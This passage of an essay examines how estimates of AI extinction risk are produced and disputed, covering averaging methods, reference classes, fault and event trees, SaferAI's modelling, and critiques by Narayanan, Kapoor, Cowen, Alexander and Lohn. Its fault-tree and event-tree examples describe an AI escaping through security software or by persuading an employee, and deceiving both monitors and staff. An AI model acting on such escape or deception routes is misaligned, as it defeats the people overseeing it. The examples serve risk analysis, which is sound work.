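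The 12.5% is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the eight risks divided by eight. Their geometric mean, the eighth root of their product, is 2.7%. The 1.6% headline figure is a kind of geometric mean.

The method of averaging can make a large difference. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.01% risk of extinction and the other with a 40% risk. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 20%, and the geometric mean is 0.6%. Bates's method, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back to a probability, gives 0.8%.

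Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 500 with a 0.01% risk of extinction and 500 with a 40% risk. We should expect 0.05 extinctions in the first group and 200 in the second, which is about 20% of all cases. An insurer of 1,000 houses with the same mix of fire risks would go bankrupt if it used the 0.8% average and planned for eight fires, because it should expect about 200.

The arithmetic mean therefore gives the probability of extinction, while the geometric mean gives a typical value when the possible values differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

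The overall risk in the simulation can't be 1.6%, because about 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk. The arithmetic mean of all the simulated totals is 9.65%.

You can calculate that figure without a simulation. If the computer draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the totals is the product of the steps' arithmetic means. Using ranges therefore doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe, but it does show how the risk is spread across the worlds. The fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

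The same survey can support an estimate of 18.7%, 9.65% or 1.6%, depending on how its answers are averaged. The table's 18.7% and the 1.6% both use geometric averaging of odds, which pulls an average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5%, but averaging the odds this way gives about 91%. The table averages the answers for each step before multiplying the steps together. Most of those answers are above 50%, so the step averages come out high, which is why 18.7% is so much higher than 9.65%. The 1.6% comes out low because it averages the totals after multiplying, when most of them are far below 50%.

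The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. If three equally good forecasters say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the geometric answer of about 1% may well be better than the arithmetic mean of 3.7%, which depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. But each simulated total combines one person's answer about incentives with other people's answers about alignment and the rest, so it isn't really a forecast, and perhaps nobody believes it. When the respondents gave their own totals, the average was 23.2%.

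Bates doesn't put much weight on any single average, and the essay's main recommendation is sound. If the risk is either 0.01% or 40%, it would be very useful to find out which, because people could go ahead in the first case and stop in the second. Someone who knows only that the average is 20% can't see how useful finding out would be.

However, the survey doesn't show how the risk is really spread. One person may answer 50% because she thinks alignment is either trivial or hopeless and doesn't know which. Another may answer 50% because he thinks success will depend on luck, however much anyone learns beforehand. Research could settle the question for the first person but not the second, though both gave the same answer. The simulation uses the disagreement between people, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the world.

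The 9.65% figure is the risk of existential catastrophe, which can happen without extinction. If an AI that takes control has a 25–50% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction is about 2–5%.

### What happened in similar cases

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to give a base rate, and then adjust for what is special about the case in front of them. Nobody has built superintelligence, but Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), argues that it still belongs, at least loosely, to several classes of events that have happened before. He collected figures for each class and averaged them, giving less weight to those he found less informative. These are his results for extinction over fifty years:

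| Past cases | What he measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species it wipes out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
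| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The first mean is more than a thousand times the last. A person's starting estimate of the risk will be high if they think superintelligence is like the arrival of humans among the mammoths, and close to zero if they think it is one more item on a list of possible disasters.

There is as much room for choice within a reference class as between classes. The figures for intelligent species include the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. Some also adjust for humans being exceptional, since most new species don't wipe out many others.

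No invention has ever caused human extinction, which makes the risk from a new one hard to estimate. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption under which the estimated chance after *n* inventions without an extinction is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). This gives about 6% if only seven past inventions looked threatening enough to count, and 0.6% if 81 did. Those figures are close to the two ends of his range, so much of the range may come from deciding what counts as a threatening invention. An equally standard assumption, that every possible rate is equally likely at the start, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 11% and 1.2% for the same two counts.

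His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. The classes mostly concern what happens once AGI exists, so these estimates are closer to the risk if AGI is built than to the overall risk.

His figures for control are much higher. In them, AI ends up with between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16–26%. He got these figures by looking at how much of the Earth's land humans use, how much wealth governments and companies control compared with individuals, how often major inventions transform society, and how much work AI might automate. Governments and companies are a natural comparison because they can do things no single person can, and that comparison gives an average of 20%.

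A value of 20% in this 5–60% range could mean that an AI economy controlled a fifth of the world's resources under human law, with nobody having lost control of anything. It could also mean a one-in-five chance of AI taking everything. The range therefore doesn't measure the chance of takeover and can't replace the 40% chance of takeover in the earlier examples.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the document is rough, and at least two of its averages are impossible. The mean for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, but the lowest figure used to calculate it is 34.3%. One of the averages for deaths caused by current AI is higher than the highest figure in its class.

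Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. He presents his figures as a starting point and recommends using likelihood ratios to adjust them for other arguments.

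How far someone must adjust her estimate to reach a 20% risk depends on where she starts. A combined likelihood ratio of 1.25 is enough if she starts at 1 in 6, but she needs a ratio of 6 if she starts at 4% and more than 800 if she starts at 0.03%. A ratio of 6 seems plausible for someone who finds the default argument fairly convincing, but a ratio of 800 would require an argument with hardly any doubtful steps. Someone who started at 4% because humans wiped out so many animals also can't raise her estimate because intelligence gave humans power over animals, since that would count the same reason twice.

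### A model that opponents can share

Arguments from past cases are hard to combine with arguments that divide the risk into steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model that tries to do so. Users set their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises with sliders, and the total changes to match. They can also enter the risk they infer from past cases and general arguments, and choose how much weight to give each approach.

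The weights given to different estimates can matter as much as the probabilities, and the model can't determine which weights are right. Suppose someone estimates a 20% risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, but 2% from past cases. A simple weighted average is 15.5% if she gives the first estimate three times as much weight as the second, and 6.5% if she does the reverse.

The model also includes the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, with a median risk of 9.15%, and fits a curve to how much they disagree. On that curve, about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%, and about 5% put it above 27%. This seems to understate how worried some reviewers were, since three of the eleven discussed earlier put the risk at 20% or more. One likely reason is that the model fits each question separately. A pessimist tends to give high answers to every question, and a model that mixes her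 answers with other people's will rarely produce an overall risk as high as hers. Bates's simulation may have the same problem.

An explicit model is most useful for finding the input on which people differ. In the survey table, for example, the experts' answers multiply to 29.6% and the whole group's to 18.7%, though their answers are close on most steps. They differ most on whether an AI that can do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%. Changing only that answer raises the whole group's result from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes more than half of the gap. The two groups would therefore learn more by discussing whether people could contain a misbehaving AI than whether companies have incentives to build it.

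*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a case where a shared model helped resolve a dispute. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. The model let them argue about particular assumptions and aims, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. California's legislature then made it law almost unanimously.

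Oil platforms are an easier subject, though, because biologists can count the fish around existing ones. Two people who disagree about whether humanity could contain a superintelligence can't make a comparable observation. They can still use the model to avoid spending time on steps where they agree.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have long had to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

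A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the disaster is that an AI escapes and nobody stops it. It might escape by breaking through the security software, with a 10% chance, or by persuading an employee to help, with a 20% chance. Either is enough, so engineers join them with an OR gate. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

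The disaster also requires that nobody stops the AI afterwards. Because both things have to happen, engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. If the chance that nobody stops the AI is 50%, the total is 14%. A fault tree can include alternative routes to disaster, which a single chain of steps leaves out.

An event tree works forwards from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard. If an AI tries to escape 1,000 times, automatic monitoring might stop it 900 times and staff might stop it in 80 of the remaining 100 cases, so it gets away 20 times. The tree shows what each safeguard contributes and how often they all fail.

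Both kinds of tree can mislead when several failures have the same cause. For example, an AI that is good enough at hiding to deceive the monitoring software may deceive the staff too. A Bayesian network represents shared causes with an arrow from each cause to everything it affects, and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. The earlier example of easy and hard worlds was a small Bayesian network in which the difficulty of alignment was the shared cause of three failures.

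A network also lets people revise the whole calculation when they learn something. In that example, learning that ordinary training had failed raised the estimated chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 87.5%.

None of these methods supplies the probabilities needed to estimate the risk of extinction. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times and look up how often they fail. There are no such records for superintelligence, so the inputs to a fault tree for extinction are still guesses, although the tree organises them better.

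### What the new models can measure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed recent attempt to apply these methods to AI. The researchers have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. For each kind of attack, they estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

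Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $64 million.

In this method, researchers first choose representative attacks, divide each into parts they can estimate, and estimate the damage without AI. They then choose tests of AI ability relevant to each part and ask experts what would change if an AI could do every task in a test up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers in a Bayesian network, using Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. The result is, for example, a probability that annual damage exceeds a certain amount.

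One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as the experts. To check the part of the process done by people, they asked a security specialist to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one specialist in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

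Their method also makes testable predictions. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems master a particular hacking test. Security companies should be able to see it, and if it doesn't happen, something in the model needs correcting.

Murray and colleagues think the method could also work for loss of control, but they haven't shown this, and several parts of it would be hard to transfer. There is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate how often one might begin, and no level of risk without AI to compare with. The method usually produces an expected amount of damage per year, which isn't much use for a disaster that can happen only once.

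They acknowledge other gaps. Their estimates focus on average damage and so probably understate the risk where a few rare events cause most of the harm, and extinction is the most extreme such event. The attacks they model resemble ones that have already happened, which they consider reasonable for a forecast of the next twelve months. They can't add up their separate models to get a total risk.

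For simplicity, they also set the leak term to zero. This standard part of such networks is the probability that the outcome happens in a way the model doesn't include. Leaving it out may matter little for ransomware. In the dispute about extinction, the leak term might make up most of the probability, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can know how a superintelligence would win.

### Nothing to check the answer against

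By September 2026 researchers still hadn't agreed on how to build such models. Jackson, Murray and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts and list the open questions. The workshop was mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it covered only some forms of loss of control.

Traditional methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail. A reactor has a limited number of parts, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI might do. Many current risk models may give only a lower bound, because they cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues expect this to be especially hard to fix for loss of control, which has no past cases and no agreed list of the steps involved.

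Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might affect each other, and a model with ten has 45. Most models assume that the inputs are independent, even though an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Estimating all the links would require data that nobody has, and a very detailed model built on guesses can look much more accurate than it is.

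The hardest problem is validation. Researchers can't check a predicted risk of human extinction against past cases, as they can with floods, and the models are meant to help prevent the event that would test them. None of the simulations, reference classes or engineering models produced so far gives a validated probability of extinction. Bates's 1.6% and Freitas-Groff's 0.03% are as unvalidated as any figure above 20%.

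Researchers can still test parts of a model. In some trials, beginners attempt a hacking task with and without help from an AI, and researchers use the difference to check whether the experts' estimate for that step was reasonable. Modellers can also change one input at a time to see which ones affect the total most. If doubling an input hardly changes the total, they don't need to know that input precisely. These checks can reveal a bad model, but a model could pass all of them and still be wrong about extinction.

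Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several different models and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Agreement between models with different structures is some reason for confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. But agreement is much weaker evidence when the models share their inputs. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* and Bates's simulation both fill in Carlsmith's list of steps with the opinions of people who were already interested in AI risk, so if they had reached the same total, that would have been only weak evidence for it.

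## Must a double-digit probability rest on a validated model?

Nobody has a validated model of extinction from AI, so anyone who requires one before accepting a double-digit probability must reject the 20% figure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for this kind of requirement in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which argues that governments should ignore all the probabilities in circulation. They republished the essay in October 2026, the month after Hubinger's post.

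Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't object to researchers forecasting extinction risk or to companies using the forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts people has to explain why, and they don't think a bare number is an explanation. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence, and they want readers to treat a probability of extinction the same way.

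### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, one of which is to use past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers it looks at, which is accurate enough to run a business. Suitable past cases are harder to find for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that people could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can help, but think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. Freitas-Groff's averages for different reference classes differed by a factor of more than a thousand, which supports their view.

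Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. They can then calculate roughly how often an asteroid should cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. That estimate rests on much shakier assumptions and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

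Another difference, raised in a reader's comment under the essay, is that an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do, so scientists can first calculate the risk if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because developers have to make their systems do what customers want in order to sell them, and nobody can say what AI would be like without any of that work. This is a good objection to an unconditional p(doom), but a weaker one to an estimate of the risk under current conditions, which assumes that ordinary product work continues and nobody does much more.

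That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Amanda Shendruk calls the resulting estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Harford jokes that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads make up a number. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that AI experts and superforecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models behind the estimates, only the sort of speculation about superintelligence that anybody might offer.

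### Can a track record replace an explanation?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's probabilities for very unlikely events if she can't explain how she reached them. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion on the Brier score, another standard measure.

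The numbers are this large because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred. Even for those events, F's expected advantage in the logarithmic score is only around 0.01, so it averages about 0.0001 over all events. Luck affects every individual score far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference grows with the square of 1 divided by the difference:

(1 ÷ 0.0001)² = 100,000,000

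If G never went below 20%, the same rough formula would give 1 ÷ 0.2⁴, or 625 questions. Fewer questions are also needed if F and G forecast the same events, because luck then affects both in much the same way. It would then take roughly 100,000 questions to detect a floor of 1% and about 300 to detect a floor of 20%.

It is even easier to detect the error when someone often gives a 20% chance to things that almost never happen. If she gives that chance to each of 20 unrelated events and her estimates are right, there is only about a 1% chance that none of them happens.

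The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against trusting an estimate of 1% when the true risk might be one in a million, but a weak argument against an estimate of 20%. It also rests on the assumption that extinction is rare, but if the default argument is right, extinction is not rare once somebody builds superintelligence.

The 20% is still open to the simpler objection that a forecaster who has been right about elections for years may have no skill at predicting superintelligence. Her record wouldn't persuade anyone if she announced an alien landing. A record of forecasting AI would be more relevant, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want people to forecast AI's progress and its economic effects. But they warn that such questions are often less important than they sound. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan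 and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question was really about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think the question had much bearing on policy.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) can show commitment. Many forecasters belong to circles that already worry about AI. Little evidence exists that might correct these people, and few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

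Later forecasters may also copy earlier forecasts. Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, but they can instead reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This has worked for some questions about covid policy. But when there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median.

These are reasonable suspicions, but biases can also make people underestimate the risk. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone may refuse to work on it, while people who do work on it have careers and shares that give them a motive to think the risk is small. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they leave them out because they think the burden of justifying numbers falls on the people who want restrictions.

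One of their reasons for expecting inflated forecasts is mistaken. They say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the high end, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. But reporting the mean earns the best average score, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 40%, her best report is about 20%, and that number is not inflated.

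### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asks for a formal model as well as a better explanation. Early in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection probably favours AI systems over humans, and he put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that biology and economics have many formal models of such processes. He asked how "secure, robust, and validated" a model had to be before a well-known figure in the field felt justified in announcing 80%.

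Cowen wanted any such model to include two factors. The first is that people will use and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to be pleasing, at least for a while. The second is that people can offer AI systems something like an employment contract, which rewards good results even when the employer can't watch the work. If the systems don't mind risk, economic theory suggests that such a contract might get them to behave ideally.

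In his October 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen welcomed a paper by Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes with the words "we finally have a model of some of these claims". In their model, companies use AI to produce things, including more AI. Some selfish machines distort production in favour of machines, and they can displace those that produce efficiently for people. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. Cowen suggested changes to the model that might avoid this result. Costs could rise as the machines multiply, people could have better options than destroying a bad machine when they find one, and the selfish machines might grow at the expense of other machines and leave humans alone.

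The model is useful because Cowen can point to the assumptions he doubts, but it doesn't contain a probability of catastrophe. Someone who wants one still has to judge subjectively how likely it is that costs will stay flat and that AI systems will be hard to inspect. Other economists have also written about the danger, including Jones (2023) in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which is about economic growth versus existential risk.

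Cowen has also asked for models that people can test. *Modeling p(doom) with TrojanGDP* quotes him on the podcast *EconTalk* comparing AI with covid and climate change, for which researchers publish models and check them against data. *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* quotes his complaint that twenty years of serious discussion had not produced "a single model", and then offers one.

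A reply under *Tyler Cowen's challenge* argues that a model of the kind he wants could not have predicted some of the largest changes in history. One example is the threat that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes came to pose to the giant ground sloth. The apes lived on a different continent, and a sloth could have crushed one in a fight. There was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. A forecaster would have had to speculate about apes inventing weapons, which would not have looked much like science.

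The sloth example shows that an event can happen even though no testable model would have predicted it, but not how often such speculation comes true. Somebody could have made up a thousand other stories about the apes' descendants, and nearly all would have been wrong.

More recently, Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use, according to the journalist Matthew Yglesias in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias answers that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. That is some evidence that they understand the industry, but it is hardly evidence about extinction, because a bet that everyone will die can never pay out.

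### Probabilities for things that happen once

Some critics go further and say that probability makes no sense for an event that can't repeat. Scott Alexander answers them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the chances are quite different. A space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, and if the experts give the number, it doesn't have to guess what they mean.

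Alexander also denies that a probability has to reflect how much someone knows. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if you know it is fair, and also if you know it is biased but have no idea which way. Your knowledge is very different in the two cases, and anyone who wants to know how much knowledge an estimate is based on can ask.

Alexander's best evidence is that some people are good at estimating the probabilities of unique events. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might put the impeachment of a president at 17%, and events to which it gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who used such numbers would make better decisions than one who picked them at random, so probabilities for unique events can be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on this principle, but they object that nobody has demonstrated this skill for extinction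 from AI. A good record on impeachments doesn't show that forecasters can estimate that risk.

Probabilities also make inconsistencies easier to catch. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off a whole country's electricity for a day. Of a million possible worlds, 10,000 contain the attack and one ends in extinction. If the attack happens, he can raise his estimate of extinction to one in 10,000 at most. If he raises it to 1% instead, one of his earlier numbers was wrong. Someone who started at 10% and gave the attack an 80% chance can't consistently go above 12.5% after it. Neither of them could check this if they had only called extinction "unlikely" or "a serious danger".

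### A low number needs support too

Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a month before he asked Hendrycks for a model. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do to the world, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely, including extinction, which he calls a "distant possibility". He also thinks pessimism leads to more pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than how a complicated new world would hold together.

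In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies that it is a fallacy to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or kill us. Listing a hundred such possibilities wouldn't make the chance of being killed 1%, since by the same reasoning, listing another hundred would halve it.

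Scott Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode responding to each of his arguments, calls this use of 50% "insane". The rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, and a person who knows nothing can't give each of these 50%. But Alexander doesn't need the rule, because nobody is that ignorant about AI. He accepts that most technologies have not come close to destroying the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, and adds that AI is more dangerous than a new way to crack walnuts. He gives, without a calculation, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction in his reply to Cowen, and a 20% chance that it does so before 2100 in his essay on probability.

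Anyone who rejects 20% because no validated model supports it must also reject a confident 0.1%. If only alignment and oversight can prevent extinction once somebody has built superintelligence, each would have to work about 97% of the time to keep the risk that low, and no validated model supports that figure either. Including other protections in the estimate would mean guessing how well they work too.

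People can easily move from "nobody knows" to a low probability without noticing. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions of AI catastrophe vary so widely "because we are clueless" and that superforecasters, who give very low figures, are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but if we are clueless, we can't know that the superforecasters are closer.

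A double-digit probability needs a validated model only if every other probability does too. But it does need reasons that other people can examine, as does a probability of 0.1%. Most of the figures people quote in interviews come without such reasons.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the probabilities but ask experts for more than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you can be sure of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to the degree 1/6. Since only two sides are definitely blank, as many as four might have a star, or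 4/6.

Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief measures the evidence for something, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. In his other example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the remaining 0.2 doesn't support his innocence, because if she is unreliable we have learned nothing.

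To apply this to AI, an expert would divide her confidence into three parts that add up to 1, for catastrophe, against it, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Very different triplets can then give the same 20%:

| For, against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
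|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| [0.001, 0.004, 0.995] | 0.1% | 99.6% | 20% |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% |

An expert with the triplet in the top row claims to know everything relevant. She thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of causing catastrophe and that more research won't change that. An expert with the next triplet has almost no evidence either way, and the little he has runs four to one against catastrophe. If both say 20%, a minister will think they agree. But only the second expert has given the minister a reason, and a strong one, to find out more before anyone builds superintelligence.

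The last row shows a weakness of the formula. A person with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it gets a probability of 100%, no matter how ignorant she is. If the formula split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would get 60%, and the expert in the second row would go from 20% to almost 50%. So the expert's 20% depends as much on Lohn's formula as on the evidence.

The triplets also affect what happens when someone combines experts. Lohn takes one who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If everything else is ignorance, the evidence fails to establish catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails, so the combined Belief is

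1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 32%

If the rest of each opinion is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the two opinions agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. One standard method ignores the cases where they disagree and gives 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%. The same two opinions can therefore produce 32% or 4%. Another method counts disagreement as ignorance. Lohn concedes that having several methods that can give strange results is a serious shortcoming, and that the three numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

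A Plausibility close to 100% means little by itself, since almost any claim about an unprecedented event would have one, even the claim that aliens will land. The most useful part of Lohn's proposal is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Alexander has little reason to object, because he says that people who want to know what lies behind a number should ask.

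### Who has to justify the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, especially if the limits mostly hurt some groups. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which they say would make people and companies give up something useful because of a speculative danger.

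The same principle could count against the companies. Most of the people whom a superintelligence might kill never agreed to the risk, and death is a worse imposition than losing access to an open model. Véliz doubts the forecasts, but she told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions, and she compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crash. A drug company has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, even if nobody has proved that the medicine is dangerous. If AI developers had to meet that standard, the lack of any validated model would be a reason not to build superintelligence.

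Cowen considered a version of this argument: would you board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land? He answered that staying on the ground wasn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. He argued that AI offers immense benefits, might help with other dangers, and will come from China if Americans hold back. He saw no prospect of international cooperation.

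These considerations are serious, but they are predictions of the kind Cowen has just said nobody can make. In the same post, he also expects the good from radical technological change to outweigh the bad considerably. The end of stability doesn't imply that every way forward is equally dangerous, and people can still refuse one that nobody has checked for safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and another reader asks in a comment how they can know this if the risk is so uncertain. They promise an argument in a later essay. Until they give it, their claim is as much a forecast about existential risk as Hubinger's 10%, but without a number.

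Everyone involved has to justify their position, but the people whose mistake would be hardest to undo should have to justify theirs the most. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can lift an unnecessary pause, although people may die in the meantime for lack of medicines that AI would have discovered, and emergency powers tend to become permanent. This doesn't show that the risk is 20%, but it makes "you haven't proved it" a weaker answer from someone building superintelligence than from someone who only doubts the number.

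### Does it matter whether the risk is 2% or 20%?

A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because both are so high that governments should try to make them hundreds of times smaller. This seems right for cheap measures. Better security at AI companies and access for outside evaluators would be worth having at 2%, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

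The difference between a 2% and a 20% risk could decide whether to take a measure with serious downsides, such as a long delay. Suppose a ten-year delay would halve the risk of extinction from building superintelligence. Suppose also, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from any cause as soon as it existed. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to up to 600 million deaths. If the risk is 20%, halving it saves 10% of eight billion people on average, or 800 million, which is more than would die because of the delay. If the risk is 2%, halving it saves only 80 million. The lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of 15%. This counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay at a much lower risk, and so would someone who expects less from superintelligence.

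Politicians may not do this arithmetic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. They conclude that everyone might as well leave the numbers out, because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn them back into vague fears. But without the number, Khan's listeners would have learned only that she considered herself an optimist, not that she put the risk at 15%.

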